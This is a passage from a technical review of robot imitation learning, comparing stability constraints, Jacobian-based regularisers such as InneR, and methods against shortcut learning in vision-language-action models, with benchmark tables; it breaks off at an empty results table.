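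The penalty depends on an accurate dynamics model. If an engineer used the equations of system 1 for a robot that follows system 2, the penalty would push a below −0.4. This would multiply the size of the robot's errors by at least 1.3, whereas they would shrink if a were left at zero.

Shen, Peng and Huang (2025), in *Denoising-based Contractive Imitation Learning*, compared their method, DeCIL, with Stable-BC and with noisy behaviour cloning, which adds noise to the policy's inputs during training. DeCIL needs no equations for the robot. One network predicts the next state from the current one, and a second corrects this prediction and chooses the action. During training, the second network receives the true next state with random noise added and has to recover the original, so it learns to pull disturbed states back towards the demonstrations.

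In one simulated task, a robot crosses a road junction while another driver approaches. These are the average rewards for different numbers of demonstrations:

| Method | 2 | 10 | 50 | 2, new driver | 10, new driver | 50, new driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 6.95 | 11.89 | 14.05 | 7.73 | 14.19 | 16.60 |
| – with noisy inputs | 6.99 | 12.21 | 14.00 | 7.47 | 14.36 | 16.19 |
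| DeCIL | 8.99 | 12.22 | 14.53 | 9.80 | 14.71 | 16.53 |
| Stable-BC | 10.66 | 13.51 | 14.88 | 12.34 | 15.96 | 17.27 |

Stable-BC had the highest average for every number of demonstrations, and its lead was largest with two. Noisy inputs made little difference. The new driver, who ignores the robot, was meant to test a distribution shift. But every method in the table earned more reward with this driver than with the familiar one, so the last three columns are weak evidence of robustness.

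The results were different on simulated robot arms from MetaWorld, with ten demonstrations per task and noise added to the state in use:

| Method | Button, no noise | Button, noise 0.0005 | Button, noise 0.002 | Drawer, no noise | Drawer, noise 0.0005 | Drawer, noise 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3317 | 1354 | 1266 | 4253 | 3922 | 824 |
| – with noisy inputs | 3351 | 1795 | 1287 | 4248 | 3753 | 1069 |
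| Diffusion policy | 3369 | 1475 | 950 | 4274 | 1235 | 242 |
| Stable-BC | 3130 | 1347 | 1249 | 4248 | 3926 | 927 |
| DeCIL | 2984 | 2632 | 1862 | 4378 | 4386 | 4002 |

Here Stable-BC did no better than plain behaviour cloning, while DeCIL lost much less reward as the noise increased. Shen and colleagues explain that Stable-BC needs an accurate dynamics model and that its penalty is hard to compute for states with many dimensions. They have an interest in the outcome and don't report how carefully they tuned Stable-BC. On a third task, pulling a coffee mug, DeCIL scored below plain behaviour cloning at every noise level, although most of the gaps were within the variation between runs.

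The diffusion policy did badly with noise, even though diffusion had helped on the hard problem from Simchowitz and colleagues, so an architecture that avoids one kind of growing error can still be sensitive to another.

DeCIL encourages contraction but doesn't guarantee it. For small noise with variance σ², its denoising loss is roughly σ² times the squared size of the second network's slopes, so training makes that network less sensitive to errors in the predicted state. But this applies to the predicted next state, which the robot reaches only if the action is right, and Shen and colleagues bound the action error only on demonstrated states. They list DART, which adds noise while the demonstrator is acting, as a baseline but report no results for it. DART would have been the most interesting comparison because it creates the kind of spread that should help, according to the theory.

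### Soft and hard stability in a generative policy

The earlier stable models mostly learn one way to move from each position. *Let the Dynamics Flow* combines a Lyapunov function V with flow matching, so the policy can choose among several. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues allow any velocity that lowers V, whereas previous methods often required the velocity to follow the direction in which V falls fastest.

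For example, suppose the goal is at (0, 0), the hand is at (10, 0), and V is the squared distance to the goal. V decreases fastest when the hand moves straight left, but velocities of (−0.5, 3) and (−0.5, −3) also lower V, so the policy can pass an obstacle on either side. If the network outputs (2, 3), which would move the hand away from the goal, the method can replace the outward component with a small inward one and keep the sideways component.

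The soft variant checks velocities at random positions during training and penalizes those that don't lower V. Another penalty keeps the hand within the region where these checks take place. The hard variant corrects the velocity inside the network, as in the example, so a violation is impossible in continuous time. It also requires an invertible transformation between the real space and the space where the method measures V, which limits the choice of network and slows it down.

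A real controller moves in discrete steps, and a step can break the guarantee. From (10, 0), a velocity of (−0.1, 3) lowers V at first, but after a full second the hand is at (9.9, 3), which is 10.3 from the goal and farther than where it started. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues therefore add a stricter condition that accounts for the step's length. They attribute one older method's occasional failures to ignoring this problem.

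They tested the policies on LASA, a set of 30 handwriting movements with seven demonstrations each. Every movement ends at a fixed goal. They measured the error on the demonstrated paths and then ran each policy 900 times, including from starting points outside the demonstrations:

| Method | Error on demonstrated paths | Runs that missed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, no constraint | 2.14 | 40.2% |
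| – soft constraint | 2.40 | 0% |
| – hard constraint | 2.66 | 0% |
| PUMA, an earlier soft method | 2.20 | 0% |
| CLF-DM, an earlier Lyapunov method | 3.49 | 1.1% |

The constraint somewhat reduced accuracy on the demonstrated paths, but the differences were small compared with the variation between movements. PUMA did at least as well as the new method here, which suggests that simple movements don't need a generative policy.

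On ten movements with three to six crossing routes each, PUMA still reached the goal every time but missed most of the routes. The average distance from a demonstrated point to the nearest generated point was 51.7 for PUMA, 2.5 for the soft variant and 3.7 for the hard one. The unconstrained policy also averaged 2.5, but 28% of its runs missed the goal. Some paths from the hard variant left the demonstrated area before turning back to the goal, which the success rate doesn't measure.

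In a simulated chemical reaction with a 1,682-number state, the variant with the hard guarantee always reached the right final state from random starting states. The soft variant missed it in 2.3% of runs because it sometimes settled in a different state, and the unconstrained policy never reached it.

The main price of the hard variant is speed. These are the numbers of velocities each could compute per second on the same graphics card:

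| Variant | Handwriting | Hand position and orientation | Chemical reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft or unconstrained | 342 | 148 | 49 |
| Hard | 17 | 13 | 14 |

The soft penalty applies only during training, so it adds no computation at run time. At 13 updates per second, a hand moving at 20 cm per second travels about 1.5 cm between updates. This update rate is fast enough for many tasks but may be too slow for catching a slipping object.

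Pérez-Dattari and colleagues also used the hard variant to teach a humanoid robot to insert a cylinder into a container from 15 demonstrations. They report that the robot reached the goal from most starting positions and that it recovered after they pushed its arm during some attempts. They give no success rate and ran no other policy on the robot, so the evidence for recovery from physical pushes is much weaker than the evidence from simulation.

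### Guarantees about the model and about the robot

The humanoid's failures came from workspace limits and collisions with its own body. The motion model includes neither, since it contains only the position of the hand. Convergence is proven for this model, in which the hand moves as commanded, but on the robot it depends on how well a separate controller carries out the commands.

Some mismatches do little harm. If the policy commands the arm to move half of the remaining distance at each step, and the arm covers only 60% of each command, 70% of the distance remains after each step instead of 50%. The arm still arrives, but more slowly. A shortfall like the one Lee and colleagues measured between two Franka arms might therefore matter less to a policy that keeps correcting itself.

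A delay in the position readings can be worse. In the model, a policy that commands the whole remaining distance normally reaches the goal in one step. But if its readings are one step old, a hand that starts 10 cm from the goal goes to 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10 cm, and repeats this cycle forever.

The assumption also fails when the cylinder makes contact with the container. If the cylinder catches on the rim, the policy keeps commanding a movement towards the goal, but the hand stays where it is and V stops falling. The model doesn't include forces, so it can't represent the small sideways movement or lighter pressure that would free the cylinder.

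### Goals, cycles and images

If someone moves the container, a stable policy with a fixed goal will still return to the old location, even after a push. *Elastic Motion Policy* addresses this by treating the Gaussian mixture as a chain of links. When an object moves, the method moves the end of the chain with it, bends the other links as little as possible, and fits new stable motions to the result. It does this about 30 times a second, whereas its predecessor took minutes. The method still depends on cameras to locate the object, so an error in the estimated location causes an error in the goal.

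A policy that must settle at a single goal cannot keep repeating a motion such as stirring or wiping. The Lyapunov function V must fall throughout the motion, but after one full circle the spoon is back where it started, so V has the same value as before. Contraction can allow a cycle if the policy also receives the time as an input, because all paths can then converge to one that keeps repeating. Without the time input, a contracting motion can only settle at a point. Every task in Pérez-Dattari and colleagues' experiments ends at a single goal.

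The largest gap between these methods and most current robot policies is that these methods don't take camera images as input. In the motion model, a command changes the hand's position in a known way, but its effect on an image depends on the lighting, the objects and what the arm hides. An image also shows only part of a scene. The chemical reaction shows that a large state alone isn't the obstacle, since its 1,682 numbers describe the system completely. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both leave images to future work. A robot could use a vision system to find the goal and a stable policy to move there, but the guarantee would cover only the movement.

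## A direct test against generic penalties on sensitivity

Researchers who propose a constraint seldom compare it with a generic penalty using the same demonstrations and network. Christie and colleagues did this for inner product regularization (InneR), comparing it with two penalties on the policy's overall sensitivity. InneR assumes that a change which is irrelevant in one state is also irrelevant in similar states, but the engineer doesn't specify which changes are irrelevant. Like most of the stable motion models, the policies they tested receive a list of measurements, such as object positions, instead of camera images.

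### What a policy ignores

Suppose a policy has n inputs and m outputs. Its Jacobian J(s), the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the inputs at state s, has m rows and n columns. A small change Δ in the state therefore changes the action by about J(s)Δ. To measure the size of that effect, the engineer chooses a matrix M that sets how much each part of the action counts. The squared size is then ΔᵀA(s)Δ, where

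A(s) = J(s)ᵀ M J(s)

Christie and colleagues set M to the identity matrix, which counts every part of the action equally.

The null space of A contains every Δ for which this size is zero. These changes don't affect the policy's output, at least when they are small. A policy with more inputs than outputs always has such changes. With 16 inputs and 4 outputs, for example, at least 12 independent directions of change have no effect. But the null space can vary between states, so a bowl may have no effect on the policy's output in one state and affect it in the next.

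### Shrinking responses and aligning them

In the kitchen example, the hand should follow the cup and ignore the bowl. Suppose a nonlinear policy has J = (1, 0.5) in one state, so the hand moves 1 cm for every centimetre the cup moves and 0.5 cm for every centimetre the bowl moves. In a similar state it has J = (1, −0.5). The two matrices, with a semicolon between rows, are

A₁ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.25] and A₂ = [1, −0.5; −0.5, 0.25]

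Their eigenvalues measure how strongly the policy reacts along two perpendicular directions. Each matrix has one eigenvalue of zero, because the policy ignores one direction in each state. But the two directions differ, so the average of the matrices has no such direction:

Ā = [1, 0; 0, 0.25]

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.25. If both states shared a null space, the smaller eigenvalue would be zero. InneR penalises the smaller eigenvalue's share of the total, which is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

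The standard generic penalty comes from Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. It uses the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries in J. The two penalties favour different policies:

| Policy | J in state 1 | J in state 2 | Squared norm | InneR penalty | Hand movement if the cup moves 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
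| Original | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.25 | 0.2 | 10 cm |
| All responses halved | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, −0.25) | 0.31 | 0.2 | 5 cm |
| Null spaces aligned | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 10 cm |
| Cup and bowl treated alike | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 5 cm |

Halving every response reduces the squared norm by three quarters, but the hand then covers only half the distance to the cup. Aligning the null spaces removes the reaction to the bowl without weakening the reaction to the cup.

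The last row shows a weakness of InneR, which doesn't penalise a shortcut that the policy uses consistently. A linear policy has the same Jacobian in every state, so its InneR penalty is always zero and can't help choose among the weights that fit the original kitchen demonstrations. The Frobenius penalty favours the wrong weights. Hoffman and colleagues note that for linear models it is the same as the ridge penalty, which split the weight evenly between the cup and the bowl.

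Christie and colleagues also tested a nuclear norm penalty from *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (Scarvelis and Solomon, 2024). The nuclear norm is the sum of J's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate responses. The penalty pushes weak and strong responses toward zero equally, so it tends to remove weak ones altogether. This is useful if the weak responses are noise, but if a hand responds strongly to the cup's horizontal position and weakly to its height, the penalty may stop it from adjusting to the height at all.

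### Grouping similar states

The relevant inputs can change during a task. When a robot stacks one block on another, it can ignore the lower block until it has picked up the upper one. InneR therefore requires a shared null space only within groups of similar states.

It defines similarity by the policy's current responses. For each state in a training batch, it finds the directions to which the policy reacts and selects the states whose directions match best. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions. The distance between two states is

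‖V₁V₁ᵀ − V₂V₂ᵀ‖

A group usually contains eight states, including the original. The objects can be in quite different places in these states, as long as the policy responds to the same kinds of change.

InneR then averages A over the group and sorts the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The penalty for the group is

(λ_{m+1} + … + λ_n) / (λ_1 + … + λ_n)

The numerator excludes the m largest eigenvalues because a policy with m outputs may need to react along m directions. Training adds γ times the average penalty to the imitation loss and forms new groups at every step. The gradient calculation treats the denominator as a constant, since the network could otherwise lower the penalty by amplifying its strongest responses.

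A diffusion policy gives a distribution over actions for each state instead of a single action, so InneR replaces A with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much that distribution changes with the state. Because a change in the state can alter the distribution's spread as well as its mean, Christie and colleagues usually left 2m directions free for diffusion policies.

Because the groups depend on what the policy has learned so far, InneR can reinforce an early mistake. Christie and colleagues warn that a large γ can dominate training before the policy has learned which inputs matter, and force every state to share one null space.

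### Reaching a goal among irrelevant inputs

The first simulations used a point that moves in four dimensions. In the basic version, the 16 inputs were the point's position, the goal's position and eight irrelevant numbers. The point had 40 steps to reach the goal, and the researchers measured its remaining distance over 1,000 random starts and ten training runs. A harder version had two goals, and the sign of the last input determined which was correct.

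The test compared InneR with plain behaviour cloning, the two norm penalties, and a global variant of InneR that treats the whole batch as one group. All methods used the same demonstrations and networks.

With one goal and 100 demonstrations, increasing the number of inputs from 8 to 32 raised the error from 0.5 to 7.4 for an ordinary network, but only from 0.2 to 0.9 with InneR. With 16 inputs, InneR brought the error below one unit with 100 demonstrations, while plain behaviour cloning needed 400. The norm penalties did worse than plain behaviour cloning for every number of inputs tested. They reduced the size of the Jacobian but made its null space less consistent between states.

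The global variant matched InneR with one goal but did worse with two, because the relevant inputs then depend on the switch.

The researchers also tested a shortcut of the kind that de Haan and colleagues called causal confusion. In the two-goal task, they gave the irrelevant inputs a correlation of 0.9 with the correct goal during training and removed it in the test. These are the average distances from the goal:

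| Network | Plain behaviour cloning | InneR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Diffusion | 5.2 | 2.7 |

Both norm penalties again did worse than plain behaviour cloning. The global variant did worst with the ordinary network, which shows that a false assumption about structure can do more harm than a generic penalty.

InneR halved the error but didn't remove it, and the demonstrations gave it some evidence for telling the irrelevant inputs from the goal coordinates. At a correlation of 0.9, a linear prediction from an irrelevant input leaves 19% of the variance in the matching goal coordinate unexplained, so the demonstrations include cases where the two don't match. The kitchen recordings had no such cases for the cup and the bowl.

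The point-moving task also suits InneR unusually well. The right action depends only on the four differences between the goal's coordinates and the point's, so only four directions of change matter for each goal. InneR leaves exactly four directions free for an ordinary network.

### How the researchers tuned the penalties

Christie and colleagues chose the weights of the norm penalties by trying values over several orders of magnitude, then kept them fixed across the point-moving experiments. They report that larger weights steadily increased the error. But a weight of zero is the same as plain behaviour cloning, so a norm penalty that does worse than plain behaviour cloning has too much weight. The search suggests that these penalties didn't help on this task, but a smaller weight would probably have increased the error less.

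The experiments compare InneR with only one family of generic regularisers. They leave out weight decay, dropout, noisy inputs and the kind of information bottleneck that worked well for Wen and colleagues.

### Landing a drone

In the second, harder set of simulations, a small drone had to fly to a target and land, using four motor commands. The researchers added irrelevant inputs to the 19 basic ones, which described the drone's position, orientation, speed, rotation and target. A landing counted as successful if the drone came to rest upright and within 5 cm of the target horizontally.

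One test repeated the 0.9 correlation between the irrelevant inputs and the target. Another passed all the inputs through a reversible transformation that mixed relevant and irrelevant information in every number. These are the success rates:

| Test | Network | Plain behaviour cloning | InneR | Global variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation removed | Ordinary | 77.0% | 88.4% | 34.3% |
| Correlation removed | Diffusion | 59.4% | 76.6% | 68.0% |
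| Mixed inputs | Ordinary | 76.8% | 86.4% | 35.0% |
| Mixed inputs | Diffusion | 68.4% | 69.1% | 77.6% |

InneR clearly helped the ordinary network in both tests. It helped the diffusion policy in the correlation test but made almost no difference in the mixed-input test, where the global variant did best. InneR's advantage also disappeared when the researchers gave the diffusion policy the positions and orientations of three other drones: InneR succeeded 80.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% for plain behaviour cloning.

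With 700 demonstrations, InneR raised the ordinary network's success rate from 88.4% to 98.8%, but it brought no improvement with 100 or 300. Built-in rotational symmetry, by contrast, usually helped most when demonstrations were scarce. InneR probably needs more demonstrations because it first has to learn from them which directions matter.

The norm penalties did very badly on the drone task. With mixed inputs, the ordinary network landed the drone 7.5% of the time with the Frobenius penalty and 5.2% with the nuclear penalty. A drone has to react quickly when it starts to tilt, so weaker responses are especially dangerous. This comparison was less fair than the earlier one because InneR's weight fell from 0.2 or 0.3 in the point-moving task to 0.01 for the drone, while both norm penalties kept their old weights. Christie and colleagues don't report searching for new norm penalty weights.

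### A coffee maker, two cubes and a pot

The researchers trained diffusion policies on a real Franka arm to close the lid of a coffee maker, stack two cubes and push a pot into a marked area. A vision system tracked the objects and gave the policy their positions. In the hardest condition, the input also included the positions of an apple, an orange and a banana, which were irrelevant to the task.

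All the methods received the same 25 or 50 demonstrations per task, along with rotated and mirrored copies. The policies therefore already had the benefit of one domain-specific constraint. With 20 trials per task, the average success rates were:

| Distractors | Plain behaviour cloning | Nuclear penalty | InneR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Three | 18.3% | 18.3% | 56.7% |

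With three distractors, the gap between InneR and plain behaviour cloning is nearly five standard errors, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain it. But Christie and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, and they didn't test the Frobenius penalty or the global variant on the arm.

To see what the penalties changed, the researchers measured how far the commanded hand position moved when an object moved by 1 cm. On the coffee maker task, the nuclear penalty reduced the response to relevant objects by 71% and to distractors by 69%. InneR reduced them by 6% and 19%, respectively. The real policies changed in much the same way as the small matrices above.

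It's surprising that such a modest change in the response to distractors could triple the success rate. The measurements are averages over many states, so they may miss large reactions at critical moments, such as just before a grasp. Small errors could also have compounded during the task. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The nuclear penalty reduced the policies' overall sensitivity by a factor of more than 100 on every task. A smaller weight might have preserved more of the useful responses, especially since the penalty performed poorly even without distractors.

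### Where generic penalties help

Jacobian penalties work better on the problems researchers designed them for. Hoffman and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. The Frobenius penalty made it more resistant to random noise and to small changes chosen to fool it, and training took about 1.3 times as long. On digits from a different collection, however, the penalty raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.3%, while ordinary weight decay raised it to 83.3%.

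Generic limits can also help behaviour cloning when the problem is sensor noise. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) capped how quickly a policy's action could change with its input. Under noise chosen to cause the most damage, the cap raised a simulated humanoid's reward from 2348 to 3548. Without noise, the reward fell slightly, from 5399 to 5313. They used a different cap for each robot and found that too tight a cap hurt performance in normal conditions.

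The Frobenius penalty can even suit fast movements. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) used it to remove jerky control signals from simulated characters that learned backflips and parkour. These policies learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for following a recorded motion. If the penalty weakened a response the character needed, it could fall and lose reward. In behaviour cloning, weakening such a response may hardly change the training loss, because the demonstrations contain few situations where that response matters.

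These successes mostly involve small disturbances that could come from any direction, so it makes sense to reduce sensitivity uniformly, whereas distractors require a selective reduction. The arm experiments fit this pattern. When the researchers added 1 mm of noise to the object positions in the coffee maker task, with all three distractors present, InneR succeeded in five of ten trials, the nuclear penalty in four and plain behaviour cloning in two. Ten trials per method are too few to rank them, but the nuclear penalty no longer looks much worse than InneR.

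### Between generic and domain-specific

InneR makes a stronger assumption than a norm penalty, because it requires similar states to share the same few relevant directions. But nobody has to specify that bowls or bananas are irrelevant. It also requires less structure than TransMASK, from Parekh and colleagues, which assumes that each entry in the input is either relevant or irrelevant. InneR can find a direction that combines several entries, which is why it could still help when the researchers mixed the inputs. With mixed inputs in the two-goal task, an ordinary network had an error of 4.4 under plain behaviour cloning and 2.4 with InneR.

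Christie and colleagues haven't tested InneR on camera images, which are a much harder case. With only 16 inputs, InneR already made training 6.5 times slower for an ordinary network and five times slower for a diffusion policy, though it adds no computation when the robot runs. Scarvelis and Solomon found a way to estimate the nuclear norm penalty with as few as two extra evaluations of each part of the network. Christie and colleagues hope to adapt such estimates to InneR's eigenvalues.

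Even with faster calculation, InneR would probably need a separate system to turn images into object positions or similar features, as it did on the real arm. A bowl moving on the left of an image changes different pixels than one moving on the right, so no single direction in pixel space corresponds to "the bowl moved". No other research group appears to have replicated the results yet.

The arm experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much domain knowledge helps. An engineer who knew that the fruit was irrelevant could have deleted its position from the input. The policy's inputs would then have matched those in the condition without distractors, where plain behaviour cloning succeeded 73.3% of the time. With the fruit in the input, InneR succeeded 56.7% of the time, recovering about 70% of the success rate that plain behaviour cloning lost when the fruit was added. The nuclear penalty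 recovered none of it.

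## Large robot models: shortcuts that survive more data

Christie and colleagues trained each policy for a single task, with at most a few hundred demonstrations. Vision-language-action models learn from far larger datasets, and many researchers hope that enough data will rule out failing policies without anyone specifying what is irrelevant. Broad pretraining seems to have made these models more robust, but fine-tuning them on a narrow set of demonstrations can bring shortcuts back.

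### How the models learn

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text that can, for example, answer questions about a picture. Researchers then train it on robot recordings paired with written instructions. Some models, such as OpenVLA, predict actions as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. Others, such as π0, pass their internal features to a second network that generates a short sequence of movements. Users usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations from their own robot before relying on it.

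The robot training is still behaviour cloning. Given an image v, an instruction ℓ and usually the robot's own state q, the model learns a policy π(a | v, ℓ, q) that reproduces the recorded action a. The loss doesn't require the model to use the instruction. If every recording from one laboratory shows the robot picking up a can, the laboratory's appearance predicts the action as well as the instruction does.

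Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, looked for this problem in Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many sources. They analysed 27 of its sub-datasets, which several well-known models had used for training. To measure the variety within a sub-dataset, they compared the image features u and v of randomly chosen recordings:

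diversity = 1 / E[exp(−t‖u − v‖²)]

The value is low if most pairs of images look alike, and t sets how similar two must be to count as alike. The sub-datasets were far less varied than ordinary image collections, probably because moving cameras and rebuilding scenes takes a lot of work. They also hardly overlapped, which Xing and colleagues call fragmentation.

They then told three models trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one sub-dataset and the can task from another, so the models probably inferred the task from the scene.

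### Why mixing narrow datasets creates a shortcut

Xing and colleagues explain the shortcut with a model of two equally large sub-datasets. Let u be something that matters to the task, such as the instruction, and v something that doesn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. The two are independent within each sub-dataset but can be correlated in the mixture. The researchers measure the correlation by

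2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

The entropy H measures variety in bits, so two equally likely options have 1 bit and four have 2 bits. The mutual information I is the number of bits of information that knowing either u or v gives about the other. If the sub-datasets share no tasks and no viewpoints, the measure equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each sub-dataset.

With one task and one viewpoint per sub-dataset, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four of each per sub-dataset, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third, but the mutual information is still 1 bit. The policy can still use the viewpoint to narrow the possible tasks to four, though it now needs the instruction to choose among them.

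Sharing tasks and viewpoints between sub-datasets can remove the correlation. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on their measure that falls as the overlap grows and reaches zero when the sub-datasets share everything. The bound is too optimistic if the sub-datasets contain the shared tasks and viewpoints in different proportions. Suppose two sub-datasets both include a red and a blue cup and a left and a right camera. In the first, 90% of recordings have the red cup and, independently, 90% are from the left camera. In the second, both figures are 10%. The bound is zero, but 82% of the images from the left camera still come from recordings with the red cup.

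### Breaking the correlation with data

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues trained policies in LIBERO on two sub-datasets, each pairing a different set of object positions with a different range of viewpoints. They then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. More variety within each sub-dataset, or a smaller gap between the two, took all three kinds of policy from complete failure to some success. The one exception was that more object positions did not help a diffusion policy that received no instructions.

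More variety can also reduce performance. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, a small vision-language-action model's success rate in the swapped test fell to zero.

They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, with one object always filmed from the left camera position and another from the right. After they swapped the viewpoints, π0 succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75% and eliminated the shortcut.

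Like the extra demonstration in the kitchen, this "bridge" supplied missing information but didn't fully determine the policy. π0 could still have followed the instruction only for the third object and the viewpoint for the first two. It evidently learned to follow the instruction for all three, perhaps because of its pretraining. The bridge also added demonstrations, and the experiment had no control with the same number of ordinary demonstrations.

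Augmentation needed no new demonstrations. The researchers used an image generator to show each recording from the other viewpoint, which raised success to 55%. In a separate test, swapping objects between images also reduced the shortcut. Both methods require a person to choose what to vary.

### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of changes. As *LoopVLA* (2026) describes it, the benchmark varies seven things: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the instruction, lighting, background textures and sensor noise. These are the success rates in percent for OpenVLA and for OpenVLA-OFT, a version with a different fine-tuning recipe:

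| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 10.4 | 56.4 |
| Arm's starting position | 3.5 | 38.6 | 31.9 |
| Instruction | 23.0 | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 76.8 | 88.7 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Sensor noise | 15.2 | 49.9 | 75.8 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| Overall | 15.6 | 55.8 | 69.6 |

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* that the first two score 76.5% and 95.3% on the unchanged tasks. The wrist camera helped a lot when the other camera moved, presumably because the wrist view of the gripper still resembled the training data.

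Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports overall scores of 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5. Its own model's score is only about ten points below the 98.2% it reached on the unchanged tasks. The paper notes that viewpoint changes and large rearrangements are still unsolved. An overall score can hide such weaknesses, as π0.5's low score in LIBERO-PRO with moved objects suggests.

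Small differences between papers' results also mean little. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026), for example, ran only 1,506 of the LIBERO-Plus tasks (15%), once each. With samples of that size, a two-point gap between models could be due to chance.

### Predicting a future without the background

Kim and colleagues' method, DILL, assumes that viewpoint, background, lighting and image quality are irrelevant. It first trains two video encoders on about 158,000 robot recordings and altered copies of them. The task encoder learns to produce similar features for two versions of the same clip, such as one with a new background and one from another camera. The domain encoder learns to produce similar features for different clips with the same alteration. Both minimise the average of

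−log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z, z_k⁺)/τ) ]

Here z and z⁺ are the features of a matching pair, sim is their cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the candidate partners in the training batch. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when a clip resembles its own partner more than the other candidates. Another term discourages correlation between the two encoders' features.

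The policy then learns to predict the task features of the next part of each recording and to keep its description of the present uncorrelated with the domain features. It chooses its action from this description and the prediction.

Kim and colleagues tested DILL with a version of the swapped-viewpoint experiment. These are the results in percent:

| Version | Success, familiar pairs | Success, swapped pairs | Did a task linked to the viewpoint |
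|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 68 | 0 | 73 |
| – with the altered copies | 82 | 2 | 69 |
| – also predicting ordinary video features | 76 | 0 | 65 |
| DILL without future prediction | 50 | 62 | 3 |
| Full DILL | 66 | 58 | 5 |

The second row is a fair control because it had the same architecture and altered data. The altered data alone barely reduced the shortcut. Future prediction improved success on familiar pairs but wasn't responsible for removing the shortcut. On a real robot, a version that used present task features instead of future ones followed swapped instructions 83.3% of the time, compared with 80.2% for full DILL and 29.7% for plain behaviour cloning.

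DILL's headline result on LIBERO-Plus is 69.1%, averaged over only the changes in camera, lighting, background and noise. This is 11.4 points above the best competing model in the comparison, which was OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera. With the wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT averages 78.6% on the same four changes. Neither version of OpenVLA-OFT had DILL's altered data.

The matched control gives better evidence for the constraint. It averaged 38.2% on the four visual changes, about 31 points below DILL, even though both scored about 82% on the unchanged tasks. The controls used altered copies only in pretraining, so it remains unclear whether altering the LIBERO demonstrations themselves would have worked as well.

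Across all seven changes, DILL averaged 50.8%, compared with 58.5% for OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. When the instruction changed, DILL succeeded 2.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues don't report the matched control's score on this test, so it's unclear whether the constraint caused the low score.

### Directing attention to the relevant parts

A person looking at a cup sees it sharply while the rest of the table is blurred. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, imitate this with a network that marks the robot and the objects relevant to an instruction. Unlike the masks discussed earlier, theirs don't remove anything from the policy's input. They only guide its attention during fine-tuning, through the penalty

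‖ā/Σā − w/Σw‖²

where ā is the policy's average attention to each image patch and w is the mask's value there. This assumes that everything outside the mask is irrelevant, but the policy can still use the rest of the image if that helps it imitate. When the attention penalty and the imitation loss push the weights in opposing directions, the method removes the conflicting part of the penalty's push. This happened in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without the correction.

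Sun and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on eight simulated tasks with 500 demonstrations each. Adding irrelevant objects to the test scenes cut average success from 83% to 41% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 88% to 71% with the attention penalty. On five real tasks with new distractors or an open cabinet door, the penalty raised average success from 27% to 53%.

Both methods used the same demonstrations and training steps, but the masks supplied extra information. The network that produced them had learned from human labels, including labels on recordings from the researchers' own scenes and from MimicGen, the source of the simulated tasks. The comparison has no baseline trained on images with added distractors. Such a baseline would have needed no labels and made much the same assumption, that objects outside the mask don't matter to the task. That assumption is risky if the mask leaves out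 an obstacle.

### Making the instruction easier to use

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) imposes the constraint that the policy's visual features shouldn't reveal which task the robot has to do. Its method, task scrubbing, trains a classifier to identify the task from those features, while the visual part of the policy learns to make this difficult. Wen and colleagues used the same kind of adversarial training to hide a robot's previous action.

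The total loss is L_action + w·L_task. The classifier learns to reduce L_task, but the method reverses the gradient of L_task before it reaches the visual part, which therefore learns to increase L_task. The visual features still contain information about the task after training. Gerigk and colleagues think the features change so much during training that the instruction becomes the more reliable signal.

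They trained models on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. Both versions of each model used the same demonstrations, with these results in percent:

| Model | Swapped, plain | Swapped, scrubbed | Familiar, plain | Familiar, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
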